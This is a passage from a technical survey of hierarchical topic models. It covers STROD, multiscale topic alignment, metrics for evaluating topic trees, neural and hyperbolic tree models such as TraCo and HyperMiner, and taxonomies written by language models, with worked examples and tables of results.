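Wang and colleagues report that STROD took 18 minutes on 1.5 million biomedical abstracts, while the other methods took a day or more. They also ran each method ten times on the same 10,000 documents and measured the average divergence between matching topics. On computer science abstracts, the divergence was 0.0001 for STROD and at least 1.6 for the three alternatives, including hPAM. On paper titles, which are much shorter, STROD's rose to 0.61, still well below the others. This consistency makes it practical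 to revise a tree by hand, but it isn't evidence of accuracy.

### Unique child topics do not make a unique tree

STROD relies on a theorem that M₂ and M₃ determine the child topics if the two tables have the form above, every weight is positive and the topics are linearly independent. Wang and colleagues conclude that applying the method recursively recovers the whole tree. However, their formulas treat two words from the same child as independent draws from that child's word distribution. This is correct for a leaf, but generally not for a child with children of its own.

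Suppose sports is a child of the root and has soccer and hockey below it, each with a parameter of 1. Two independent draws from sports would both be "pitch" with probability 1/16, but two sports words in the same document are both "pitch" with probability 1/12. As in the earlier LDA example, this is because a document that uses the soccer topic once is more likely to use it again. The equation is therefore inexact at the root. It is exact at the sports node, but the method can reach that node only by using estimates made at the root. The uniqueness theorem covers one step at a time, under conditions that the upper steps of a deeper tree usually violate.

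The number of children per node is a separate choice. Wang and colleagues used five in their main comparisons. They also offer a rule based on the eigenvalues of E₂, which measure how much each direction contributes to the table of word pairs. Under this rule, the number of children is the smallest number of directions whose combined share exceeds a threshold, typically between 0.7 and 0.9. If the five largest eigenvalues are 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, a threshold of 0.7 gives two children and a threshold of 0.9 gives four.

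A later version, described in *Towards Interactive Construction of Topical Hierarchy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2015), leaves the shape of the tree to the user, who can expand, merge, split and move topics without disturbing the rest of the tree. To guarantee this, the method keeps the unaffected leaves unchanged and sets each internal node's parameter to the sum of its children's parameters.

Under that condition, the sports node in the earlier Dirichlet tree had no effect on the documents. The documents would have the same distribution if that tree put hockey and finance below a shared node instead. Users can freely rearrange such a tree because every arrangement gives the word counts the same probability.

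### Linking models with different numbers of topics

Fukuyama, Sankaran and Symul (2022), in *Multiscale analysis of count data through topic alignment*, fit flat LDA separately for a range of values of K and then link topics across the models. They developed the method for biological data, in which samples correspond to documents and species or genetic sequences correspond to words.

The links can be measured in two ways. Product alignment multiplies the two topics' shares in each document and adds the results, so strongly linked topics occur in the same documents. Transport alignment moves the topics' total shares from one model to the other. It multiplies each amount moved by the difference between the two topics' word distributions, and chooses the moves that make the sum smallest. The amount moved between two topics is the weight of their link.

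Strongly linked topics across successive values of K form a path. Several topics in one model can belong to the same path, so there may be fewer paths than topics. Two scores then describe each topic. For a topic v and a topic v′ in a larger model, let out(v, v′) be the fraction of v's weight that goes to v′, and let in(v, v′) be the fraction of v′'s weight that comes from v. Coherence averages the smaller of these two fractions over the links between a topic and the others on its path. Refinement is

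$$r(v)=\frac{K}{L}\sum_{\text{larger models}}\;\sum_{v'}\text{out}(v,v')\,\text{in}(v,v'),$$

where K is the number of topics in v's own model and L is the number of larger models. If all the topics that descend from v descend only from v, refinement reaches its maximum of K. If every topic receives equal weight from all K earlier ones, refinement is 1.

Unlike hLDA, alignment lets a topic draw on several topics in the previous model, so the links need not form a tree. Fukuyama and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no theoretical guarantees, and they use simulations to show how the diagnostics behave.

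Their main simulation used 200 data sets, each with 250 samples, 1,000 dimensions and five true topics. The number of paths levelled off at five as K increased, and the extra topics had low scores. In another simulation, some topics were nearly identical, as when one strain of bacteria replaces another in an otherwise similar community. These topics separated only at K = 6 and K = 7, so a researcher who fitted only K = 5 would have missed a real distinction.

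Fukuyama and colleagues also aligned topics fitted to multinomial data without any topic structure. LDA still returns as many topics as the researcher requests from such data, but the number of paths did not level off, coherence was close to 0 and refinement was close to 1. These values provide a baseline that a single fitted tree lacks. If a real collection gives similar values, its apparent splits are probably noise. In an analysis of vaginal bacteria, they examined the topics at both K = 7 and K = 12 instead of choosing one.

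However, this baseline tests only for topics, not for a hierarchy. The five-topic data came from flat LDA, which has no parent topics, yet the resulting diagram can look like a hierarchy. This is because some fitted topics at K = 3 cover several true ones and split as K increases. The fairer null model for a claimed hierarchy is therefore flat LDA with enough topics. One can simulate data from the fitted flat model, align its topics in the same way, and see whether the real data differ. Fukuyama and colleagues propose a check of this general kind, called a posterior predictive check.

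### Real parents and compromise topics

A coarse topic may bring together topics that belong together, or it may be a compromise that exists only because K is too small. Suppose every article is entirely about soccer, hockey or mortgages, and a method must sort the articles into two groups with the least squared error. It has to merge two of the topics. Merging topics with shares p and q costs

$$\frac{pq}{p+q}\,\|\varphi_1-\varphi_2\|^2.$$

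If soccer and hockey share "team" as before, and the mortgage topic is half "loan" and half "bank", the squared distance is 0.5 between soccer and hockey and 1 between mortgages and either sport.

| Shares of soccer, hockey and mortgages | Cost of merging soccer and hockey | Cost of merging soccer and mortgages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.133 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.1 | 0.113 | 0.082 |

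In the first row, the method finds a sports topic. In the second, it merges mortgages with one of the sports, although no topic has changed. The switch happens when mortgages fall below one-seventh of the articles. (Real splitting methods differ in detail, but any method that minimizes total error has some reason to save its topics for common subjects.)

Fukuyama and colleagues interpret high refinement with low coherence as a sign of a mixture of topics. This can identify a topic that is about to split, but it doesn't show whether its parts belong together. When K increases from 2 to 3, sports splits cleanly into soccer and hockey, and the soccer-mortgages compromise splits just as cleanly, so both have the maximum refinement of 2. With product alignment, the link from sports to soccer contributes 0.5 to coherence, while the link from the compromise contributes 0.82 because the compromise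 is mostly soccer. Sports, the real parent, therefore looks more like a mixture than the compromise does, which is reasonable because a summary parent is by definition a mixture of its children.

Other evidence can distinguish the sports topic from the compromise. Soccer and hockey articles both use "team", whereas soccer and mortgage articles have no words in common. Refitting the model with different proportions of articles can also help, because the sports topic returns whenever mortgage articles are common enough to need their own group, while the compromise appears only when they are rare. In documents that mix topics, the children of a real parent may also occur together more often than flat LDA would predict. If soccer and hockey shared no words and rarely appeared in the same article, the counts would give no reason to put them under one parent, even if the label "sports" seemed natural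 to a reader.

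## Measuring the quality of an inferred hierarchy

Many of the usual scores for a fitted hierarchy hardly depend on which topics sit under which parents. One can test any score by keeping the topics fixed, reassigning children to parents at random, and checking whether the score falls. If it doesn't, a good score is no evidence that the hierarchy links the right topics.

### Held-out likelihood and word intrusion

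Held-out likelihood can detect a misplaced topic only for some models. In hLDA, a soccer article needs a path that includes both the sports and soccer topics, so moving soccer under finance would make the article less probable. But if a researcher builds the tree afterwards by grouping the topics of a flat model, the likelihood doesn't depend on the tree.

Likelihood is also a poor guide to whether people can make sense of the topics. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested this with a task called word intrusion. They showed people a topic's five most probable words, mixed in random order with an intruder, a word improbable in that topic but prominent in another. The intruder should be easy to spot if the topic has a recognizable theme. For one *New York Times* topic, seven out of eight people picked "taxis" as the intruder from a list that included "legislation"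 and "republican", but "taxis" was one of the topic's own top words.

The researchers compared LDA, its predecessor pLSI and the correlated topic model, fitting 50, 100 and 150 topics to newspaper and Wikipedia articles. The correlated topic model generally predicted best, but its topics did worst in the tests with human judges. People tended to identify fewer intruders correctly in models with higher likelihood. The differences in prediction were small, though, and the correlated topic model had the best log-likelihood in only three of the six comparisons.

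Chang and colleagues also note that correlated topics may confound the results, because an intruder from a closely related topic is harder to spot. This is a constant risk in a tree. "Puck" is harder to spot among soccer words than "mortgage" is, so a hierarchy can score badly because it made related topics siblings.

### Automatic coherence

Human studies are slow, so most researchers use an automatic substitute, normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words v and w it is

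$$\text{NPMI}(v,w)=\frac{\log\dfrac{P(v,w)}{P(v)\,P(w)}}{-\log P(v,w)},$$

where P(v, w) is the probability that both words occur in the same short window of text, often ten words long, in some reference collection. The value is 1 if the words only ever occur together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never meet. A topic's coherence is the average over all pairs of its top words.

Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, reviewed 40 papers on neural topic models. All claimed better coherence, but none had used human evaluation. The evidence that NPMI matches human judgement came from older models, so the researchers repeated the human tests with LDA and two neural models, using at least fifteen people per topic. One of the neural models clearly scored highest on NPMI. People were also better at finding intruders in its topics, but when they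 rated topics directly, they preferred LDA's.

The rank correlation between NPMI and the human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the task and the texts. Hoyle and colleagues also simulated comparisons between models by drawing random sets of topics. Of the differences that were significant under NPMI, 31 to 48 per cent did not appear in the human scores. The best alternative measure still had a false discovery rate of about one in five.

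NPMI favours obscure topics because it scores rare words higher than common words with the same tendency to appear together. If two words each occur in 1 per cent of windows, and half of the windows containing one also contain the other, their NPMI is 0.74. If each occurs in 10 per cent of windows with the same overlap, their NPMI is 0.54. A topic made of stock-table abbreviations such as "6mo", "otc" and "qtr" scored 0.56, although people rated it only 1.6 out of 3. A topic about city government scored 0.09, although everyone found its intruder. Parent topics consist largely of common words, so a method can raise its average coherence by making its upper topics narrower, even though a hierarchy needs them to be broad.

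Human tests can also fail to recognise a valid topic. Only 23 per cent of people found the intruder in a topic with "bedroom", "taxes" and "broker", although this is a real theme in a newspaper that prints property listings. Coherence and word intrusion each assess one topic at a time, so shuffling the links between topics leaves coherence unchanged and would affect word intrusion only if the choice of intruders depended on the tree.

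### Four measures made for trees

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling topic hierarchies with the recursive Chinese restaurant process*, introduced two measures that later work adopted. Specialization is the distance between a topic and the word frequencies of the whole corpus,

$$\text{spec}(k)=1-\cos(\varphi_k,\varphi_{\text{corpus}}),$$

where the cosine is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no words in common. It should rise from the root to the leaves. (Some papers leave out the subtraction, including Isonuma, Mori and colleagues (2020), in *Tree-Structured Neural Topic Model*, so their scores should fall instead.)

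Affinity compares a parent p with its own children C and with the other topics N at the children's level:

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\cos(\varphi_p,\varphi_c)\quad\text{against}\quad\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n\in N}\cos(\varphi_p,\varphi_n).$$

The first number should be larger than the second.

The other two measures use lists of top words. Parent-child coherence averages NPMI over pairs with one word from each topic. As *CobwebTM* (2026) explains, it leaves out words that are on both lists, so that a child can't score well by repeating its parent. If W′ₚ and W′_c are the words that remain, it equals

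$$\frac{1}{|W'_p|\,|W'_c|}\sum_{v\in W'_p}\sum_{w\in W'_c}\text{NPMI}(v,w).$$

Sibling diversity, in the version that *CobwebTM* uses, is

$$\frac{\text{number of words on the list of exactly one sibling}}{\text{number of different words on the siblings' lists}}.$$

The sports example shows how differently these measures treat the two kinds of parent. We add a finance branch of the same form, with "bank" in place of "team" and two leaves, mortgages and shares, whose words are "loan" and "stock". All four leaves are equally common, and each article stays in one branch. In the shared-vocabulary tree, every article contains both words on its path, and half its words come from the parent. For simplicity, we count two words as occurring together if they are in the same article. We shuffle the tree by swapping soccer with mortgages.

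| Measure | Shared-vocabulary tree | The same, shuffled | Summary tree | The same, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialization of parents | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Specialization of leaves | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Affinity with children | 0 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Affinity with non-children | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Parent-child coherence | 0.5 | −0.25 | no pairs left | −1 |
| Sibling diversity | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

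Affinity measures overlap, so it is high for a summary parent and zero for a shared-vocabulary parent. hLDA is designed to produce the second kind, so a zero doesn't mean its tree is bad. This makes the published scores for hLDA hard to interpret. Isonuma and colleagues found that its child topics were only slightly similar to their parents, and *HyHTM* (2023) concludes that hLDA seems not to produce related parents and children, although its specialization rises as it should. *HyHTM* also bases this conclusion on reading the topics, and the links may well be poor, but we would expect low affinity even if they were right.

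Parent-child coherence has the opposite bias. It works for the shared-vocabulary tree, where "team" and "pitch" are different words that occur together. In the summary tree, soccer has no words that sports lacks, so nothing is left to compare once shared words are excluded. Longer lists would leave some words, but many of the parent's would come from its other children and rarely occur near the child's words, as with "puck" when the child is soccer.

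In *On the Affinity, Rationality, and Diversity of Hierarchical Topic Modeling*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) criticize models whose upper topics are combinations of the lowest ones, because parent and child then have the same level of detail. They also score word overlap between parent and child as a fault. This preference is reasonable, but it means that a comparison between two methods can depend on which kind of parent each one builds.

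A worse problem with sibling diversity is that it is highest for unrelated siblings. Shuffling the summary tree raises it from 0.67 to 1, because hockey and mortgages have no words in common. Specialization doesn't change, since it depends only on a topic's level. Affinity detects the shuffle in the summary tree, but of the four measures, only parent-child coherence detects it in the shared-vocabulary tree. Wu and colleagues use the coherence and diversity measures together, along with the diversity between a parent and topics that are not its children, which is sensible because a bad tree can easily score well on one of them.

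### Human categories and repeated runs

If people have already sorted the documents into a hierarchy, one can compare the fitted tree with theirs. *Label Semantic Expansion via Label Guided Neural Topic Modeling* (2026) takes each document's proportions over the child topics and averages them within each parent category of the human hierarchy. It then checks whether each document is closer to its own category's average than to any other category's. This can show that the child topics separate sports articles from finance articles. But the measure doesn't use the fitted parent topics, so shuffling the fitted links between parents and children would not change the score.

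The journal test that Mimno and colleagues used depends on the upper topics. If documents kept their leaves but the leaves changed parents, the hLDA tree would normally give less information about the journal. But disagreement with a human hierarchy isn't always an error, because the same documents can support several sensible arrangements. Someone could sort medical abstracts by disease or by method, and a tree that followed one scheme would score badly against the other.

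Stability can be measured without human categories by running a model several times from different random starts. Hoyle and colleagues found that only 11 of the 40 papers they reviewed reported multiple runs or significance tests. The stability results for STROD and for hLDA on Medline covered the topics' word distributions and the number of topics. The links between topics can change from run to run even when the topics themselves are stable, so a test of the tree should match the leaves between two runs and then check whether leaves that share a parent in one run also share a parent in the other.

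Two runs can agree on most pairs of leaves by chance, because most pairs have different parents in any tree. With 100 leaves divided evenly among ten parents, two random trees agree on about 83 per cent of pairs. A better statistic is the share of sibling pairs from the first run that are still siblings in the second, which is about 9 per cent for random trees of this size. A much higher share would rule out random links, but not a bias common to all the runs.

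### Asking people about the links

Wang and colleagues adapted the intrusion task to test the links between parent and child topics directly. They showed people a parent topic and several candidate children, one of which did not belong to that parent in the fitted tree, and asked them to pick the odd one out or say that they couldn't. They generated 160 of these questions from trees fitted to computer science titles and news articles. They also asked 200 questions about intruding phrases. Each intruder came from a sibling topic, which made the task harder than Chang and colleagues' version.

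Of these tests, the one in which people pick the intruder among a parent's candidate children responds most directly to shuffling. In a shuffled tree, they would have no reason to pick the intruder more often than chance. The test also works for both kinds of parent, because a reader knows that "team" goes with "pitch" even if the parent and child lists share no words. But people may find the intruder without looking at the parent. If soccer, hockey and tennis were wrongly placed under finance, a topic about hospitals would still stand out from the other three.

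Another method is to ask people for ratings. For *Uncovering Semantic Hierarchies in Text-Attributed Graphs via Variational EM-based LLM-GNN Synergy* (2026), three computer science graduate students rated from 1 to 5 whether each sampled concept was a special case of its parent. The students saw names and definitions written by a language model, so a well-chosen name could raise the rating of a poor group of documents.

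Requiring each child topic to be a special case of its parent is also a stricter standard than most topic models are designed to meet. In the tree that hLDA fitted to computer science abstracts, queuing was below networking. Queuing theory is not a kind of networking, but the link is useful to someone browsing the abstracts.

### Language models as judges

Recent work often uses a language model as the judge. *ReLTEx* (2026) has it decide whether parent-child relations are logical and siblings distinct. *EvoTaxo* (2026) has it give three scores: whether a path gets more specific, whether siblings form a coherent group, and whether they are easy to tell apart. Shuffling should lower the first two scores but could easily raise the third, just as it raised sibling diversity.

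These judges agree with people much more in some studies than in others. *TaxoAdapt* (2025) reports that models agreed with one human evaluator on 70 to 90 per cent of judgements about 30 paths, 10 groups of siblings and 30 single topics. Such percentages include agreement by chance. Two judges who each approved 85 per cent of paths at random would agree about 75 per cent of the time.

*TaxoAlign* (2025) compared a model's scores for whole trees with the average ratings of three annotators and found a rank correlation of 0.527, which the paper calls strong. But if the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the model and the annotators would disagree about which tree is better in about one in three pairs.

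Two other studies also measured agreement between people, which gives a fairer baseline. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Taxonomy Generation for Scientific Papers via LLM-Guided Multi-Aspect Clustering* (2025), agreement beyond chance was 0.31 between people, 0.38 between models and 0.24 between people and models. The models were at least as consistent as the people but seemed to apply somewhat different standards. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) had two people and five models rate 11 software engineering taxonomies on 12 criteria. Agreement between the two people was 0.588, measured on a different scale from the first study's. GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with people about as well as the two people agreed with each other. Llama and Mistral agreed with people much less, so the researchers dropped them.

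So a strong recent model can probably stand in for one more human rater, at least on some material, though this is a weak standard when the human raters agree so little. The upper levels of a tree may be especially difficult to rate, since *ProxAnn* (2025) found that people disagreed most about topics that were too broad or mixed several themes. *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025) found that an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, missed subtleties in how people interpreted the words when it rated the coherence of single topics.

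Good agreement with people also doesn't show that the tree describes the corpus. A language model and a human rater can both classify soccer as a sport without seeing the documents, so they would approve of that link whether or not the articles support it. A test against the articles would check whether siblings occur together in new documents, or share vocabulary, more than siblings in shuffled versions of the same tree.

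## Neural and hyperbolic topic trees

hLDA's sampler revisits every word of every document in each of thousands of rounds. Neural topic models avoid this by training an encoder, a network that converts a document's word counts directly into an estimate of its topic proportions. A trained encoder needs only one pass for a new document.

### Branching and stopping

In the tree-structured neural topic model of Isonuma and colleagues, the encoder outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution in 32 dimensions. The model draws a vector x from this distribution q and converts x into topic proportions. Training adjusts the encoder and the topics together to maximize

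$$E[\log P(\text{words}\mid x)]-\text{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,P(x)\big).$$

The first term rewards proportions that make the document's words probable, and the second penalizes q for differing from a fixed prior P. This is variational inference that uses one network for all documents.

Each word takes its own path, so a document can use the whole tree. The share θ of words that stop at each level comes from breaking a stick, as in hLDA, with a stopping fraction η for each level. The share π of paths through topic k depends on a branching fraction νₖ:

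$$\pi_k=\pi_{\text{parent}(k)}\,\nu_k\prod_{\text{earlier siblings }j}(1-\nu_j).$$

A topic's share of the document is the topic's π times its level's θ. For example, suppose ν is 0.7 for sports and 0.8 for soccer, and η is 0.4 at the root and 0.5 at the second level. The last sibling in each group takes the remainder.

| Topic | Share of paths | Share of words stopping at its level | Share of document |
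|---|---|---|---|
| root | 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| sports | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| finance | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| soccer | 0.56 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| hockey | 0.14 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| mortgages and shares together | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

The stopping fractions are the same on every branch, so a document can't discuss soccer in detail and finance only in general terms.

hLDA draws these fractions at random, whereas here νₖ is a function of x and a vector hₖ that belongs to the topic. A recurrent network computes hₖ from the vectors of the topic's parent and previous sibling. The same weights can therefore produce a vector for any new topic. *Discovering Discrete Latent Topics with Neural Variational Inference* (2017) had used the same idea for a flat list of topics.

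Part of the progression from general to specific is built into the model, as it was in the journal trees. The model divides each topic's word scores by about 10 at the root, 3.2 at the second level and 2.2 at the third before turning them into probabilities. The smaller divisors favour narrower topics further down.

The tree changes during training according to two rules. If a topic that already has children accounts for more than 5 per cent of all words, it gets another child. If a topic and its descendants together account for less than 5 per cent, the model removes them. When every leaf accounts for at least 5 per cent, the tree has at most 20 leaves, however varied the collection.

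On 32,000 reviews of laptop bags, the model trained about 15 times faster than hLDA. Its topics were slightly more coherent, with a score of 0.121 against 0.112. hLDA had much better perplexity, a measure of predictive error, but the two perplexity figures came from different approximations, so they are hard to compare.

### Repeated siblings and collapsed levels

Later researchers found that the model's trees often had less structure than their shape suggested. Eshima and Mochihashi (2023), in *Scale-Invariant Infinite Hierarchical Topic Model*, fitted the model to BBC news articles. Four of the third-level topics they listed had the same top five words: "said", "would", "government", "tax" and "election".

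*Tree-Structured Topic Modeling with Nonparametric Neural Variational Inference* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2021) also found repeated siblings, and reported that second-level topics were more specialized than third-level ones. The paper partly attributes this to the recurrent network, which generates all topic vectors from one root vector and two tables of weights, so topics can't change independently. Applying the same function repeatedly often converges to a single vector, which could explain why later siblings become alike.

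Isonuma and colleagues had added a penalty to prevent this. They intended it to make siblings perpendicular as seen from their parent, but the formula in the paper, presumably because of a misprint, is smallest when siblings point in the same direction.

Eshima and Mochihashi give a different explanation, which also applies to hLDA. When the same stick-breaking rule applies at every level, the pieces shrink exponentially with depth. In their approximation, the average piece at level ℓ is 1/(2γ + 1)^ℓ. For γ = 0.8, that is 38 per cent at the first level and 0.3 per cent at the sixth. Topics that receive so few words have little to distinguish them. Their model, fitted by Gibbs sampling, breaks off a larger fraction when the parent's piece is short. It learned trees up to six levels deep.

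They also tested the links by asking people to sort child topics under two possible parents. Their model did about as well as the best earlier one, and hLDA was competitive too. This is a more direct test than most, but it covered only the BBC articles.

Chen and colleagues build the tree from the bottom up. Their model divides each document among the leaves, and a table gives each topic's probability of belonging to each possible parent. A low temperature pushes these probabilities towards 0 or 1, so each topic belongs almost entirely to one parent. On newsgroup postings, this raised topic uniqueness from 0.43 to 0.76, where 1 means that no two topics share a top word.

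Non-neural models can also produce child topics that repeat their parents. In the same tests, the recursive Chinese restaurant process of Kim and colleagues, which is fitted by sampling, produced parent and child topics with an average cosine similarity between 0.73 and 0.82.

### Why trees fit in hyperbolic space

Many neural models represent words and topics as points, and give a topic's nearest words the highest probability. In ordinary flat space, the points of a large tree get crowded. A binary tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves, and if they are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 10, neighbours are only 0.06 apart.

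In hyperbolic space, the volume of a ball grows exponentially with its radius, just as the number of leaves in a tree grows with its depth. On a hyperbolic plane of curvature −1, a circle of radius 10 has a circumference of about 69,000, so the 1,024 leaves of a binary tree of depth 10 can be spaced about 68 apart along the circle.

The Poincaré ball represents this space inside an ordinary ball of radius one. The distance between points u and v is

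$$d(u,v)=\operatorname{arcosh}\left(1+\frac{2\,\|u-v\|^2}{(1-\|u\|^2)(1-\|v\|^2)}\right).$$

The denominator shrinks near the boundary, so small gaps there correspond to long distances. For example, sports could be at (0.5, 0), soccer at (0.8, 0.4) and hockey at (0.8, −0.4). For sports and soccer, the squared gap is 0.25, and the two factors in the denominator are 0.75 and 0.2. The distance is arcosh(1 + 0.5/0.15) = arcosh(4.33) = 2.15.

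| | Ordinary distance | Poincaré distance |
|---|---|---|
| sports to soccer | 0.5 | 2.15 |
| soccer to hockey, directly | 0.8 | 4.19 |
| soccer to hockey, by way of sports | 1.0 | 4.29 |

In the Poincaré ball, the path between two siblings through their parent is only about 2 per cent longer than the direct path, compared with 25 per cent in ordinary space. In a tree there would be no difference, because the only path between siblings passes through their parent.

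### What the geometry gained

In *HyperMiner*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022) replaced the similarity score in two existing topic models with the negative hyperbolic distance. SawETM has five layers of topics, and ETM is flat. They then used each document's topic weights to predict which of 20 newsgroups it came from, with the following percentages correct.

| Dimensions | Flat, Euclidean | Flat, hyperbolic | Five layers, Euclidean | Five layers, hyperbolic |
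|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.9 | 24.3 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| 10 | 39.1 | 40.9 | 31.7 | 33.0 |
| 50 | 43.9 | 44.4 | 35.4 | 36.0 |

Hyperbolic distance helped most when there were few dimensions. With 50 dimensions, the layered model gained 0.6 points. The flat model gained about as much, so the improvement isn't evidence that the layered model found a better hierarchy. The test also used only the lowest layer's topic weights, so it didn't assess the upper topics directly.

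The upper topics in this model are weighted averages of the topics below them, which makes them summary parents. Words near the centre of the hyperbolic space are not necessarily general concepts either. In one example they included "new" and "does", which are near the centre because they occur with all kinds of words. "The" appeared at the root of hLDA's trees for the same reason.

Xu and colleagues also tried a version that starts with a hierarchy from WordNet, a database of word meanings. It assigns a WordNet concept to every topic and pulls linked concepts together. With 50 dimensions, this raised accuracy from 36.0 to 39.5 per cent, far more than the change of geometry had. But WordNet determines the tree's depth and width, and largely its links, so the tree's structure no longer comes mainly from the documents.

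*HyHTM* also draws on outside knowledge. It splits topics repeatedly by nonnegative factorization, and at each split gives more weight to words near the parent's words in a hyperbolic space trained on Wikipedia. On newsgroup postings, coherence between parents and children was 0.287, compared with 0.240 for the same method with ordinary word vectors and 0.127 for CluHTM, an earlier method that used ordinary vectors without this reweighting. The reweighting therefore accounted for more than 70 per cent of the improvement over CluHTM, as it did on Amazon reviews. The rest may not be due to geometry, because the hyperbolic and ordinary vectors also came from different training methods.

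The paper acknowledges that two words may be related differently in Wikipedia than in the collection being analysed. In that case, the method would pull the tree towards Wikipedia's arrangement.

### TraCo: balanced links and separate levels

Wu and colleagues designed their model, TraCo, to fix three defects, which they illustrate with topics from HyperMiner. One parent topic about the army had child topics about game music and schools. Another parent and its two children were all about image segmentation, and the children also repeated each other.

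The TraCo paper attributes unrelated children and repeated siblings to the way earlier models assign parents. These models usually compare each child topic with every parent and turn the similarities into weights, which can spread a child's weight across many parents or place too many children under one parent. TraCo instead treats the assignment as a transport problem, in which every child sends an equal amount of weight and every parent must receive a set amount. The links come from the plan that minimizes the total squared distance between children and parents, weighted by the amount sent. Training then moves each child closer to the parent that receives most of its weight.

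The fixed amounts prevent one parent from collecting all the children, but they can also force a wrong link. Suppose the leaves are soccer, hockey, tennis and mortgages, and sports and finance must each receive half the weight. One of the three sports then has to go under finance, and training pulls it towards finance. The method assumes a balanced tree, but the topics in the text may form an unbalanced one.

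The second change is meant to keep child topics from repeating their parents. In many earlier models, the levels reconstruct a document together, or the upper topics are combinations of the lowest ones. TraCo makes each level reconstruct the document separately and adds a bias containing the top words of the neighbouring levels. If "team" is prominent in the sports topic, the bias already supplies it when the soccer level reconstructs a document, so including it in the soccer topic helps less. This favours shared-vocabulary parents over summary parents.

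Each level is thus close to a flat model of the whole document, and the links determine how proportions at one level add up to those at the next. The parent's share can't vary independently of its children's. In models where both levels produce words together, such variation is the main evidence for a parent.

An ablation removed one change at a time. These are the results for papers from the NeurIPS conference (formerly NIPS) and for Wikipedia articles. Higher is better on every measure.

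| Collection | Version | Parent-child coherence | Parent-child diversity | Sibling diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | full model | 0.077 | 0.958 | 0.972 |
| NeurIPS | without transport | −0.033 | 0.920 | 0.710 |
| NeurIPS | without separate levels | −0.083 | 0.772 | 0.907 |
| Wikipedia | full model | 0.167 | 0.947 | 0.960 |
| Wikipedia | without transport | −0.286 | 0.665 | 0.452 |
| Wikipedia | without separate levels | 0.030 | 0.802 | 0.918 |

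Both changes clearly help. Sibling diversity depends mainly on transport, but it is less clear why some children are unrelated to their parents. On three of the five collections, including NeurIPS, removing the separate levels lowered parent-child coherence more than removing transport did.

TraCo uses Euclidean distances, yet it beat HyperMiner on all these measures in every collection. The choice of space therefore seems to matter less than how the model forms its links and separates its levels.

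### Who chose the shape of the tree

| Model | Depth | Number of topics | Real collections tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isonuma and colleagues | fixed at 3 | adjusted by the 5 per cent rules | 2 |
| Chen and colleagues | at most 3 | learned, with a limit of 200 leaves | 4 |
| Xu and colleagues | fixed at 5 | fixed at each level | 4 |
| *HyHTM* | at most 3 | 10 children per parent | 8 |
| Eshima and Mochihashi | learned, but limited to 4 for Wikipedia | learned | 3 |
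| Wu and colleagues | fixed at 3 | 10, 50 and 200 | 5 |

Even when a model learns the number of topics, that number depends on the settings of its prior. Chen and colleagues found that their model used more topics when they increased the parameter of its stick-breaking prior, much as hLDA does with a larger γ.

None of these collections came from a known topic tree, so the experiments can't show whether the models find the right one. It would take little compute to fit a neural model to artificial corpora like those Blei and colleagues used for hLDA. For models with a fixed depth and width, one could supply the true values and check only the links between topics.

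The comparisons still rely on scores for real text. *Hierarchical Graph Topic Modeling with Topic Tree-based Transformer* (2025) combines the recurrent tree of Isonuma and colleagues with hyperbolic space. The baselines in *CobwebTM* (2026) include TraCo and a model that represents topics as boxes. *Label Semantic Expansion via Label Guided Neural Topic Modeling* uses human labels during training. It preserved the labelled parent groups better than its competitors, but its sibling topics weren't always the most diverse.

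The older scores need particular caution. *Modeling Document and Section Hierarchies in Embedding Space* (2026) tested the model of Isonuma and colleagues on US trade statutes. The model's closest match to a health topic had high coherence but consisted of rare chemical terms rather than a real theme.

### Hierarchies written by language models

A language model can also write the topic tree, representing each topic by a name instead of a word distribution. *TopicGPT* (2023) first generates a list of broad topics. It then gives the model one broad topic, the documents assigned to it and some example subtopics, and prompts it for more. If the documents don't fit in one prompt, later prompts include the subtopics found so far.

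*Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs* (2025) processes clusters of political advertisements one at a time. The language model assigns each cluster to an existing topic, or writes a new one if none fits. This resembles the Chinese restaurant process, but without the guarantee that order doesn't matter. For example, a hockey cluster can join an earlier cluster if the model labeled that one "sports", but needs a new topic if the model labeled it "soccer". The clusters arrived in an arbitrary order, so running the procedure in several orders would show how much the order affects the result.

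The prompt often sets the depth of the hierarchy. *Eliciting Topic Hierarchies from Large Language Models* (2023) defines five levels, from computer science down to items such as Dijkstra's algorithm. *LLMTaxo* (2025) asks for a broad, a medium and a detailed topic for every factual claim, and includes a starting taxonomy in the prompt. *TaxoAlign* tells the model not to exceed three levels. The width is usually more open, though *TopicMerge* (2026) describes how ClusterLLM chooses how finely to divide a collection by asking a language model pairwise questions.

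*TaxCE* (2026) groups detailed topics under broader ones until the tree reaches a chosen depth. A language model then checks whether each path from root to leaf gets more specific in a sensible way and whether documents support that combination of topics. The second check matters because a language model can write or approve a plausible tree without much evidence from the documents, and a more capable model may do so more convincingly.

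*Context-Aware Hierarchical Taxonomy Generation for Scientific Papers via LLM-Guided Multi-Aspect Clustering* comes closest here to a known-tree test. It compares generated trees with a reference taxonomy, including their headings, structure and number of nodes. But a model could match the reference from its general knowledge of the field. A stricter test would use a collection whose structure conflicts with common knowledge. For example, the soccer articles could all be about club finances and the hockey articles all about injuries. A tree based on the documents would put soccer near finance and hockey near medicine, while a tree based on the model's prior knowledge would put both under sports.

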